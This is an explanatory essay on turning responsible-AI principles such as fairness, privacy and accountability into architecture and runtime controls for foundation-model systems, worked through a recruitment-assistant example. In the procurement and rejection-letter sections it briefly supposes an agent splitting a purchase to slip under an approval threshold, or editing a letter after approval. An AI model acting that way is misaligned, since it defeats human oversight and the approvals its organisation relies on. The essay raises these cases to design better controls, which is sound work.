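# Building responsible AI principles into the architecture of foundation-model systems

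## How responsible AI was built into classical systems, and what foundation models change

Responsible AI is the practice of designing, checking and running AI systems so that they meet stated ethical standards. Governments, companies and research bodies have set out such standards in many frameworks. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) put the number at nearly one hundred and noted a degree of consensus among them. They also noted that engineers cannot build directly from a principle such as "be fair". Someone has to turn it into decisions about the system's architecture, meaning how the system is divided into components, what each component does and how they connect. For example, whether a hiring tool keeps applicants' names in the same database as their test scores is an architectural decision that determines much about privacy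 before anyone trains a model.

Their summary of the frameworks lists seven principles. Two of them are human control of technology and the promotion of human values. The other five come up in almost every discussion of system design:

- Fairness: the system does not discriminate unfairly against people or groups. A tool that turns down qualified women more often than equally qualified men fails this standard.
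- Transparency: people know when an AI system affects them, and someone can explain what it did. A candidate learns that software ranked the CV, and on what grounds.
- Accountability: identifiable people answer for each stage of the system's life and for its results. A wrongly rejected candidate can find out who approved the ranking model and who can reverse the decision.
- Privacy: the system protects personal data. A medical detail in one applicant's letter never turns up in a summary of another applicant.
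- Safety: the system does what its owners intended, securely, for as long as it runs. A fault in the scheduling code cannot cancel every interview in the diary.

### One recruitment assistant, two versions

Suppose a firm receives 2,000 job applications a month and wants software to help sort them. It could build either of two systems.

Version A is a classical system, meaning one built around a machine-learning model trained for one task, usually on data its builder holds. The firm's data scientists collect several years of past applications, mark which ones ended in a hire, and train a model that gives each new CV a score between 0 and 1. Recruiters read the highest-scoring CVs. They write the letters and keep the diary themselves.

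Version B runs on a foundation model, which is a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted or prompted to do many tasks. Researchers at Stanford coined the term in 2021, and the language models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines these models by their generality, meaning that developers adapt one base model to a wide range of uses instead of designing a new model for each. The firm sends text over the internet to a model on another company's computers and does not train the model itself. The resulting system reads the CVs, ranks the candidates, drafts replies and books interviews.

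Version B requires some new terms. The provider is the company that trained the model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the firm, which builds the model into a hiring process and uses it. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user input and that users usually cannot see, such as an instruction to judge candidates only against the published job description. Retrieval means fetching documents from a separate store and adding them to the model's input when someone asks a question. For example, when a recruiter asks whether a candidate meets the language requirement, the software first looks up the vacancy notice. An agent is a system that plans steps and carries them out through tools. Booking an interview requires an agent because the software has to read two calendars, choose a free hour and send the invitation. A foundation-model system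 is the whole product, including its model, prompts, documents, checks and tools.

### The classical recipe

Teams that build classical systems have a fairly settled order of work. *Responsible Engineering*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning systems, presents it as a grid, with principles on one axis and stages from data collection to monitoring on the other, and warns against leaving all the work to a final compliance review. For Version A, the core of this work is six steps.

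The team begins by inspecting the training data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset carry a datasheet, as electronic components do, recording why and how the data was collected, what it contains and what uses suit it. For a hiring model, this inspection can reveal bias. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported that Amazon had trained an experimental tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon neutralised the terms its staff had found but could not rule out that the models would sort candidates unfairly in some other way, and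 it eventually disbanded the team. The report relies on anonymous sources. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* defines label bias as the use of a biased proxy in place of the ideal target. In the best-known case, software that selected patients for extra care predicted their future medical costs as a proxy for medical need. Because of unequal access to care, Black patients have lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the software was less likely to select them. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed the problem and showed that predicting a more direct measure of need improved both accuracy and equity.

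In Version A the label is "the firm hired this person", which records recruiters' past choices. The team could instead use performance reviews, sales figures or length of stay. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, doubted that any option is free of problems. Reviews can be biased against minorities, and a firm has no data on how the people it rejected would have performed.

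After training the model, the team tests its results for each group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply in one month, and the model passes 200 of the men and 140 of the women to the recruiters. The selection rates are 20% and 14%, a ratio of 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that the employer may be at legal risk, so this model fails. To compare error rates, the team also has to know which applicants were suitable. If careful human review finds 250 suitable people in each group, and the model passed 175 of those men and 125 of those women, then it wrongly rejected 30% of the suitable men and 50% of the suitable women. Both measures show a disadvantage for women here, but in other cases they can disagree. *Responsible Engineering* points out that common definitions of fairness conflict mathematically,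 so the team has to choose among them. When a model failed a test, two vendors that Raghavan and colleagues studied, HireVue and pymetrics, removed or downweighted the features that correlated with the protected characteristic, then tested again before release.

The results go into a document that accompanies the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) set the template, a card that covers the model's intended uses and breaks down its performance by group, so that people can compare models before choosing one. In practice, cards often fall short of this template. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that only 37.8% of the completed evaluation sections described the data used for testing. The results were mostly averages over a whole test set, which can hide a gap like the one between 30% and 50% in the example.

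A rejected candidate may also want to know why one CV scored as it did. Two common methods need only the ability to run the model many times. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the CV, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula that holds near that one case. SHAP splits the score into contributions that add up exactly:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the candidate's score, φ₀ is the average score, and each remaining term is the contribution of one feature of the CV. A feature's contribution is the change in the expected score when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. If the average score is 0.50 and the candidate scored 0.38, the breakdown might be −0.09 for a two-year gap in employment, −0.05 for a missing certificate and +0.02 for experience.

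The team can then ask whether the gap ought to count. Courts are considering similar questions. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that a US judge had refused to dismiss a claim against Workday, which sells personnel software to other employers. The plaintiffs allege that the software can screen people out using proxies for disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. *Responsible Engineering* says that producing an explanation of this kind on demand can take 50 to 1,000 times as much computation as the prediction itself.

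The last step is to log decisions. For each application, Version A stores the input, the model version, the score, the cut-off and what the recruiter then did. Because the firm also keeps the old model, an auditor can feed in the same CV a year later and get the same score.

### Patterns for the whole system

Most of this work concerns a model and its data. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Responsible-AI-by-Design* that engineers also need guidance on the rest of the system. They said research had concentrated on the few principles that can be expressed mathematically, especially fairness, whereas ethical failures can arise at any point in development and often involve many components. Version A's model, for example, could pass every group test while the system still had faults that no test of the model would catch. A file converter might garble CVs with accented names, or recruiters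 might not scroll past the first twenty candidates shown on their screen.

The argument has a limit, because even a well-designed system will pass on the bias of a model trained on a biased label. *Responsible Engineering* warns that adjusting the cut-off afterwards cannot by itself repair such a model.

Lu and colleagues drew fourteen design patterns from a systematic review of the literature. A design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring design problem, with known benefits and drawbacks. One of the patterns is a switch that lets staff turn off the AI component and carry on by hand.

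Another, the ethical black box, is modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It continuously records the system's inputs, internal state and decisions, along with what the operator did and what followed, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident or a near miss. Designers have to choose what to record and where to keep it. The listed drawback is privacy. In Version A, for example, the box would store large numbers of CVs.

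A co-versioning registry tracks which versions of the data, model, code and configuration belong together. If Version A's scores shift in May, staff can trace the model in use back to the exact training set and settings that produced it. The registry also makes the system more complex to maintain.

The federated learner pattern trains a model without pooling personal data. If the firm has branches in five countries, each branch trains a local copy of the model on its own applications and sends only the model updates to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. The drawbacks are a risk of sampling bias and some loss of performance.

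The same group's later, longer *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is based on a review of 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners. The search ended in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, so the catalogue is a good record of what the field knew before foundation models spread. It shows that people have built components of this kind, with many examples from self-driving vehicles. The entries describe benefits and drawbacks but do not measure how much harm any pattern prevented.

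In Version B, much of what these patterns do becomes impossible or unnecessary. A black-box recorder cannot capture the internal state of a model that runs on the provider's computers. A registry cannot list training data that the provider has not disclosed, and a firm that trains no models has no use for federated learning.

### Six assumptions behind the recipe

Builders of classical systems seldom had to spell out the conditions that made their methods work. There are six of them.

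| Assumption | How Version A meets it | What a foundation model does to it |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed task | The model scores CVs and does nothing else. | One model ranks, writes and plans bookings. A new instruction can give it a task that nobody has tested. |
| Inspectable training data | The firm holds the past applications and can count who is in them. | The provider trained the model on a vast, broad collection of data. The deployer sees a summary at best. |
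| A closed set of outputs | Every output is a number between 0 and 1. | The outputs are free text and actions. Nobody can list them all in advance, so tests cover only a sample. |
| Access to the model's internals | The firm can open the model and examine its features and weights. | A hosted model takes in text and returns text, and its weights stay with the provider. A model with downloadable weights removes that barrier, but billions of numbers are not an explanation. |
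| One responsible builder | The firm chose the data, the label and the cut-off. | The provider, the deployer and the suppliers of tools and documents each control a part. |
| A version that changes only when the builder changes it | The model stays the same until the firm retrains it. | The provider can update a hosted model. A test result from March may no longer hold in June, although the deployer changed nothing. |

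According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a deployer of the large hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controls the prompt, the context and the guardrails. Guardrails are components that inspect an input, an output or an intended action and can block it. The deployer does not control the weights, the training data, the model updates or what the provider logs. Contract terms on how long the provider keeps data and whether it may train on them therefore have to partly replace inspection.

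The loss is large for training data. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), an argumentative paper on AI governance, describes this as the subject developers are most opaque about. The European Union now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the paper argues that any enforcement of such rules relies on the developer's own account. Even an honest summary would not let the firm count the men and women in the data, which it can do in Version A.

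A less obvious loss is the hiring label. In Version B, the firm instead describes a good candidate in the prompt, in words that a lawyer or a works council can read. This removes the specific fault that Dastin described, since the model has not learned from the firm's own past hires. The model can still be biased by associations it learned from its broad training data, and the firm has no way to trace those to their origin.

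*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that a lender's externally supplied model may change through new weights, new software or a service update, so the lender needs a way to notice the changes that matter and decide when to validate again. The paper also suggests that if many institutions rely on one model, someone could gather evidence on its robustness and known failure modes centrally for all of them to use. A firm that handles 2,000 applications a month would struggle to pay for such testing alone.

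### What was already weak in bought systems

Version A makes the classical approach look better than it was, because the firm built its own system, whereas many employers bought their tools. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of automated hiring assessments in April 2019 and found that the models, and the employee data behind them, were generally private. The sites mostly did not make clear whether or how the vendors validated their models. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, at least in the abstract, but only seven addressed legal compliance or adverse impact (the lower selection of a protected group), and three of those seven named the four-fifths rule.

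Vendors that analysed faces in video interviews often bought that component from a third party and lacked the ability or resources to audit it thoroughly. Vendors may well have done more in private than their websites disclosed, but outsiders could not tell. Some said they updated their models periodically, so a system could change after purchase without the employer doing anything.

Responsibility was also split between organisations. The 2023 suit against Workday concerns features that match CVs to vacancies or bring up past applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's November 2026 court filings, in which the company calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions". According to the filings, two companies built the three disputed features on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them. More than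 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. These are a defendant's arguments, and the court will not hear them until March 2027. Still, on Workday's account, the people who trained a feature and the people who used it to fill a job worked for different organisations, which is the arrangement the table attributes to foundation models.

A classical system that was bought rather than built still had a single task and a closed set of outputs. An employer who could not see inside it could still collect the scores, compare selection rates by group and apply the four-fifths rule. With Version B, the firm can do the same for the ranking if it is stable enough to test. But the drafted letters and booked interviews have no scores to compare, and fairness tests built for one task do not transfer easily to a model that does many.

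### Accountability, trustworthiness and misuse

After ChatGPT's release, the Australian group returned to the subject in *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). A reference architecture is a template that designers adapt to their own system. The group singles out three challenges: shared accountability, trustworthiness and misuse.

The system's owner, the model provider and the suppliers of outside tools and knowledge bases may all be accountable for a decision. If Version B rejects a strong candidate, the cause could be a vague system prompt, an update to the provider's model, or an old vacancy notice that retrieval fetched by mistake. To find the cause, the firm needs a record of the inputs and outputs of the model, the guardrails and every external tool. Responsibility was also split when firms bought classical systems, but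 a system like Version B has many more places where a fault can start.

Lu and colleagues use "trustworthiness" to mean that the user's prompts and the model's reasoning and outputs fit people's goals and meet set criteria. Version A can fail in essentially one way, by giving a CV a bad score. Version B can credit a candidate with a degree that isn't on the CV, or promise a salary in a draft letter that a busy recruiter sends without reading.

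Misuse becomes a design problem because a general model accepts a wide range of instructions. Nobody can ask Version A to guess which applicants are likely to take parental leave, but a manager can type that request into Version B at any time after launch. Lu and colleagues therefore call for continuous assessment of the instructions people give such a system.

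## Turning a principle into a requirement and deciding where it belongs

If a manager asks Version B which applicants are likely to take parental leave, the manager breaks any promise to hire fairly. To stop such a request, the firm has to decide in advance which component blocks it, what that component checks, and who is responsible if the request gets through.

Large organisations often begin with a management standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the policies, roles and reviews by which an organisation manages its AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards institute NIST, similarly covers how to find and handle AI risks. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, explains why nobody can compile these documents into software. The documents define no language for writing rules, no list of the actions an agent can take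 and no model of how a program runs. A firm could therefore satisfy the standard while its agent could still email any address.

Some of the objectives in such documents are easy to turn into requirements. "Access must be authorised and auditable" leads fairly directly to limited credentials and a log. Fairness, proportionality and social impact are harder because they depend on context and judgement, and Koch argues that a fixed rule can capture them only by simplifying them heavily. Koch relied on public summaries of the ISO standards rather than a clause-by-clause reading, but others have reached a similar view. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) write in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act set out clear principles without examining specific technical measures. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) describes the Act as a new layer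 of compliance for organisations that build or use AI in Europe.

### Koch's translation method

Koch, an independent researcher, proposes five steps that a team can work through in a design review. The team first extracts the objective from the standard or from company policy. It then rewrites the objective as a tuple, which is a list with a fixed set of slots:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For the objective "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders", the slots hold the following:

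- a, the actor: a purchasing agent
- x, the action: creating a purchase order
- r, the resource or outside effect at stake: the vendor's record
- φ, the condition: the vendor is on the approved list
- δ, the decision: allow or deny (for other controls it might be to escalate to a person, rewrite the action or only log it)
- ε, the evidence: a signed record of the decision
- o, the owner: the procurement department

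An empty slot shows where a principle needs clarifying. For example, "Be open with candidates" has no obvious action or condition, so the team has to ask what the firm meant.

In the third step, the team rates how well the control would work at run time, while the system is operating and before an action takes effect. Koch gives six criteria for this. A control suits run time if the harm has to be prevented, if software can observe the relevant facts beforehand, and if someone can write the rule precisely. It also helps if the rule needs little social or ethical judgement, if a mistake would be hard to undo, and if people will be able to tell clearly from the log what happened. Koch calls these criteria heuristic and gives no formula for combining them, so two teams could rate the same requirement differently.

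The fourth step assigns the requirement to one or more of four layers. The governance layer holds the objective, with its owner, thresholds and exceptions. The design layer determines what the system can do, through its tools, credentials and data. The run-time layer checks individual actions, for example with an approval gate, which holds an action until a person approves. The assurance layer covers audits, monitoring and incident reviews. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. *SARC* (2026), a comparable framework, also bases placement on the type of constraint, with separate enforcement points for hard constraints, soft constraints and those that require escalation.

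Finally, the team names the evidence and the owner. The tuple already has fields for both, but Koch makes this a separate step because a rule without attributable logs or an owner is hard to audit.

Khoo and colleagues start from an agent's capabilities rather than from principles. Their framework, developed at the Singaporean government's technology agency, derives risks from those capabilities and attaches technical controls to each risk. One capability they list is official communication, where an agent can send messages on an organisation's behalf without human oversight. A team that worked only from its principles might never think of this as a separate hazard, but it is one of the main hazards for Version B, which drafts letters to candidates.

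### The procurement agent

Koch demonstrates the method on an imagined purchasing agent that searches vendor catalogues, retrieves contract data, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and sends messages. The organisation sets five requirements.

Koch rates the first rule, the approved-vendor rule, high for run-time enforcement and splits it between two layers. At design time, the agent gets access only to the approved directory. At run time, a check compares the vendor's ID with the list before the agent creates an order.

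The second is that purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval. This is close to an ideal run-time rule because the amount is in the draft order before the order is placed, the test is a single comparison, and the approval leaves a record of who agreed and when. The threshold is Koch's illustration and comes from neither ISO nor NIST.

Third, the agent may access only the systems that purchasing requires. Koch rates this high to medium and handles it mostly through narrow credentials. He adds a run-time check on particular tools and uses logs of refused actions as evidence.

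The fourth requirement, that supplier ranking should stay fair, explainable and contestable, gets a low rating because there is no crisp test for whether a ranking is fair before the agent shows it. A small supplier may come last because its prices are high or because the scoring rewards firms with long track records, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the second reason is acceptable. Koch therefore moves the requirement out of the run-time layer. Designers choose the ranking method with fairness in mind, auditors examine the results periodically, and people review exceptions. The evidence is an audit report, a template for explanations and a register of exceptions.

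Fifth, every action that changes something must be attributable and replayable. Koch rates this requirement medium to high and splits it into two stages, since the system has to record events as they occur but people replay and review them later.

The layers also depend on each other. In this case, a vendor check is much easier to enforce when the agent has only purchasing tools.

Koch's paper presents a method and a worked example. Koch did not build the agent, try the method in an organisation or measure whether teams that use it place their controls better, and lists those tests as future work. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They reviewed the policies of three benchmarks, covering customer service, an in-car assistant and medical records, and judged that fixed rules in ordinary program code could enforce 93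 of the 126 written requirements for agents (74%). For 95% of those 93, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

That figure is encouraging for Koch's run-time layer, but it probably overstates how widely the approach applies. Hong and colleagues chose benchmarks whose policies already consisted of checkable rules, apart from the medical policy, which they had a language model write. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks they reviewed, 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Someone who starts from a principle like "be fair" still has to turn it into checkable rules, which is most of the work.

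### Five requirements for the recruitment assistant

The firm can apply the same steps to Version B. The table shows five requirements it might set and where each one went in Version A.

| Requirement | Run-time rating | Version A | Version B | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection letter goes out without a recruiter's approval | High | Recruiters wrote the letters themselves | Run time: approval gate on the email tool | Approver's name, time and final text | Head of recruitment |
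| The assistant opens only the files for the vacancy it is working on | High to medium | The team chose which records to use for training | Design: credentials for one vacancy. Run time: check on each file request | List of permissions, log of refusals | IT security lead |
| Health, pregnancy and family plans play no part in the ranking | Mixed | Training constraint: delete the fields, downweight close proxies, retrain | Design: remove such passages before ranking. Run time: block direct questions. Assurance: compare CVs that differ only in such a detail | Test results for each model version | Compliance officer |
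| The ranking treats men and women fairly | Low | Training constraint: adjust the model and test it before release | Governance: choose a measure and a limit. Assurance: monthly audit, with recruiters reviewing exceptions | Audit report, register of exceptions | HR director |
| Every qualification in a summary or letter appears in the candidate's file | Medium | Could not arise, because the output was a number | Run time: compare each claim with the file. Assurance: manual checks on a sample | Link from each claim to a passage in the file | Product manager |

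The first row is the equivalent of the EUR 5,000 gate. Written as a tuple, the rule is that the assistant may send a rejection to an applicant if a recruiter has approved that exact text. Otherwise, the system holds the letter and alerts a recruiter. The approval must be for the exact text because, if the gate only confirmed that some approval existed, the assistant could revise the letter after the recruiter had read it.

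The manager's question about parental leave falls under the third row and shows why the rating there is mixed. A run-time check can catch the question because the words are available before the model answers, but it cannot detect whether a two-year gap in a CV influenced an ordinary ranking. That part of the requirement has to be handled when preparing the CVs and in testing.

The requirements in the third and fourth rows used to constrain training. In Version A, the data scientists built both into the model, where they stayed until the next retraining. With a hosted model, the firm can only act on the inputs and measure the outputs. It has to measure again after every update, so a one-off engineering task has become a recurring one.

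The obvious substitute for a training constraint is an instruction in the system prompt, such as "ignore gaps in employment". Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that such an instruction makes unwanted behaviour less likely but does not prevent it. The instruction is still worth writing, but it should not be the only entry in the Version B column.

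The last row has no counterpart in Version A and is hard to enforce. "Do not state anything that is not in the source" is one of four kinds of requirement that Hong and colleagues found fixed rules could not enforce, along with requirements about tone, requirements to follow a set procedure, and rules that need common sense to interpret. A program can confirm that the word "chemistry" occurs in a CV, but deciding whether "studied chemistry for two years" supports "has a chemistry degree" takes a person or a second model, and either can be wrong.

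### Two ways the translation goes wrong

A team can narrow a broad principle so far that the resulting rule misrepresents it. Koch proposes judging each control by its policy fidelity, or how well it preserves the meaning of the original objective. Hong and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A programmer could enforce this by blocking the compensation tool until the customer's message exactly matches the word "compensation", but the tool would then stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

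In hiring, the most likely form of this mistake is to turn "treat men and women fairly" into "delete names and gender from CVs". In a 2022 study of fairness software, some practitioners tried to reduce bias simply by removing or ignoring the column for sex. This fails because other details in a CV can indicate gender, such as the women's colleges and women's clubs that Amazon's experimental tool picked up on.

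When a rule covers too little of a principle, the system can follow it every time without changing the outcome. The log shows that the system removed names from all 2,000 CVs this month, yet 20% of men and 14% of women reach a recruiter, the same as before. Narrowing a requirement can still be a sensible engineering choice, as Hong and colleagues say of their own example. It is a mistake, though, to mark the whole principle as done when the rule covers only part of it.

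A team can also put a good rule where the information it needs is missing. If the EUR 5,000 gate examines each purchase order separately, an agent can split a EUR 6,000 purchase into two orders of EUR 3,000 and pass both times. Each check is correct, but the organisation has still spent EUR 6,000 without approval. To prevent this, the gate needs a record of earlier orders. Kaptein and colleagues make this point about access control in general, because a list of permitted actions doesn't reflect what the agent has already done.

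Missing context of this kind is common, at least in software development. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, collected 1,361 written policies for coding agents from 64 popular projects. About 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, so no check on the agent's actions could enforce them. Another 16% depended on several events. For example, a program can check "run the full test suite before committing" only if it records whether the tests ran. Of the policies that a system could check, 73.6% relied on facts not stated in the policy, such as which command runs the tests. Hiring policies may differ, but "reject applicants who miss the deadline" also leaves out a necessary fact, the date, which is in the vacancy notice.

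*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows what can go wrong when nobody checks the rules derived from a written policy. The study used a language model to turn the policies of an airline and a retailer into rules for an agent's tools. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could begin. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, such as a flight-status lookup. Others depended on details that the relevant tool never receives. Automatic checks left 10 of the airline's 79 candidate rules and 5 of the retailer's 53.

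Yu and colleagues then successfully enforced the surviving rules, which qualifies Koch's argument a little. Software can compile part of a detailed operating policy, provided something checks the result. A management standard is much less detailed than such a policy.

A misplaced rule tends either to never fire, even in months when auditors find violations, or to block ordinary work until staff ask for a way around it. Koch considers a badly placed rule a design failure even if it executes correctly.

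### Who does this work, and what stops them

Filling in the table's owner column is easier than making someone responsible in practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies, published up to August 2025, of people who do responsible-AI work in companies. In the earlier studies, individual advocates mostly did this work on their own initiative. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated posts, such as responsible-AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. User-experience staff and programme managers often coordinate between technical and non-technical colleagues.

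That coordination is the hard part of Koch's method. Deng and colleagues report that people with a background in law, ethics or design struggle to turn policies into guidance that engineers can use, while engineers struggle to explain fairness audit results to non-engineers. More than 120 of the papers found that practitioners lacked the knowledge or training for the work, more than 120 reported that companies gave it lower priority than other AI development, and over 100 found the available guidelines and tools too abstract to apply. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, similarly finds that narrow technical remedies don't match the systemic barriers.

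These counts show how often researchers have found each problem, not how much harm it does. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore provides strong evidence that the obstacles are widespread, but only weak evidence of how to remove them. Most of the studies concern classical systems. Deng and colleagues call generative AI substantially under-studied and say it is unclear whether the findings apply to it.

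Better templates may not be enough. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed about 22 hours of meetings at one technology organisation where the governance team actively coached staff and supplied templates and training. One data scientist filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates afterwards, and only because it wanted to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist told the researchers that the project had none.

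In a study of 29 practitioners, Nahar and colleagues then generated short, surprising stories about harm that each person's own system might cause. People who read these stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as people who read ordinary ones, and they found more kinds of harm. The study measured engagement in a single session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or leads to better requirements. The result suggests that the firm should ask its engineers what could go wrong with Version B before giving them a form with seven slots.

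### Whether there is a gap to close

In Ruster and Davis's (2025) fieldwork with three start-ups, reported in *The Gaps that Never Were*, people worked out their principles and practices together, and both kept changing. Ruster and Davis reject the assumption behind everything so far, that principles exist first and practice falls short of them. They argue that talk of a "gap" that tools must "bridge" implies that principles and practice are separate and fixed, and that principles shape practice but not the reverse.

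In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) draw on 14 interviews with people who build or govern AI tools to combat human trafficking. Almost everyone in that field has a strong ethical commitment, so indifference cannot explain why some concerns shape a system while others are scaled back, postponed or dropped. They attribute the difference to people's professions and institutions, which affect what people recognise as an ethical problem. They add that many ethical decisions look like technical ones. For example, choosing which features of an online advert count as signs of trafficking may look technical, but it is also an ethical decision because the same features appear in adverts for consensual sex work.

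Both studies are small, and neither tested a method like Koch's. Their objection is weak for the rejection-letter gate, where the firm knows what it wants and only has to build it. It is much stronger for the fair-ranking row, because the firm will not know exactly what it means by "fairly" until it has seen some rankings and argued about them. Koch's steps run from the objective to the control and end with audits and incident reviews, but no step sends the team back to rewrite the objective. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) also argues that, however exactly a system enforces a rule, someone still has to judge whether the rule is adequate and revise it as circumstances change.

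For Version B, the register of exceptions is the natural place to start. If recruiters keep overruling the ranking in favour of people who took time out to care for a relative, the HR director should review the definition of fair treatment as well as the ranking prompt.

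## Choosing the model and dividing the work between components

A firm can only assign a requirement to a component if the system has one. The approval gate on rejection letters, for example, works because a separate email tool sends the letters. The reference architecture that the Australian group drew up after ChatGPT's release is a list of such components. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible AI in the Era of Generative AI*, sort them into three layers:

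- The system layer handles requests. It contains the components that gather context and write prompts, the model or models, the document store for retrieval, and any agents with their tools.
- The operation layer monitors and controls the system layer as it runs. It contains guardrails, verifiers, a risk assessor and a log of what each component received and produced.
- The supply-chain layer covers the origin of the parts. It contains registries of models and tools, bills of materials for bought-in components, and a co-versioning registry.

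Suppose a recruiter asks Version B to rank the applicants for a warehouse manager's job and draft a reply to each. In this architecture, the request could pass through six steps:

1. A context component adds details of the task, such as which vacancy the recruiter has open.
2. The risk assessor rates the purpose of the request. It would accept this one but could reject the question about parental leave. A guardrail then removes dates of birth and home addresses.
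3. A prompt generator puts the request into a template that fixes the format of the answer.
4. Retrieval fetches the vacancy notice and the CVs, and another guardrail checks what it fetched.
5. The model ranks the applicants and drafts the letters, while guardrails check the intermediate steps.
6. A verifier compares the drafts with the applicants' files, and a last guardrail checks the output before the recruiter sees it.

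The log stores a time-stamped record of each step. The supply-chain layer does nothing during the request, but its registries let an investigator find out months later which model version generated a letter.

Lu and colleagues attach seven design decisions to the architecture. Three of them largely determine how much the deployer can take responsibility for: where the model comes from, how many models share the work, and whether anything checks an answer before it is sent. Another, which matters mainly for privacy, is whether the system waits for instructions or infers the user's goals from screen recordings, mouse clicks and eye tracking.

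### Where the model comes from

A firm can train its own model, use one that a provider hosts, or download one and adapt it. *A Taxonomy of Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares such options using a review of 72 studies.

Training from scratch gives the firm complete control over the data and the training process, but few firms can afford it. The taxonomy mentions that the British government announced £100 million in start-up funding alone for its own models. Even a firm with enough money would recover only part of the classical approach. It could again count the men and women in its training data, but the model would still write free text and accept tasks that nobody had tested.

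With a hosted model, the firm pays per request and probably gets better accuracy than it could achieve itself, but it has few ways to check the model and can't be sure how the provider will reuse the CVs it sends. Hosting has one safety advantage, which Lu and colleagues call governance via APIs. Because every request goes through the provider's interface, the provider can enforce limits on use that someone with a local copy could remove. These limits protect the public from careless deployers, but they don't help the firm check the provider.

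A model with downloadable weights can run on the firm's own computers, so the CVs never leave the firm. The firm can also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. A technique called LoRA makes this affordable by reducing the number of parameters to train by a factor of 10,000. However, the firm usually doesn't know what data the model was originally trained on, and it has to repeat the fine-tuning if it switches to another model.

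Fine-tuning the model on the firm's past hires would also bring back Version A's biased label, in a model that is much harder to examine.

| Source of the model | What the deployer can inspect | What it can change | What it can prove later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in-house | Training data, weights and test results | Everything, at the cost of retraining | Which data and weights produced a result |
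| Hosted by a provider | Inputs, outputs and the provider's documents | Prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails and the choice among versions on offer | What it sent, what came back and which model it asked for |
| Adapted from open weights | Weights and its own tuning data, but rarely the original training data | The weights, through fine-tuning, and everything around the model | Which exact file it used, and what that file returns for the same input |

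A firm using a hosted model can prove which model it requested, but research cited in *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) shows that it often cannot verify which one answered. Researchers who compared answers to trivial prompts could not distinguish some services sold under a company's own brand name from freely downloadable models.

For Version B, the choice of model can differ by task. The case for open weights is strongest for ranking, because a rejected candidate may demand a rerun a year later. Being able to rerun the model matters less for letters, because a recruiter reads and approves the exact text.

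### One large model or several

Using different models for ranking and writing is a small example of what Lu and colleagues call a chain of foundation models. A chain is easier to maintain because the firm can replace one model without changing the others, but the team has to learn the strengths and faults of each. A single very large model may perform better because its developers trained it on text, images and other data together, but it ties the firm to one of the few providers that offer such a model. Lu and colleagues do not favor either option in general and recommend trying both.

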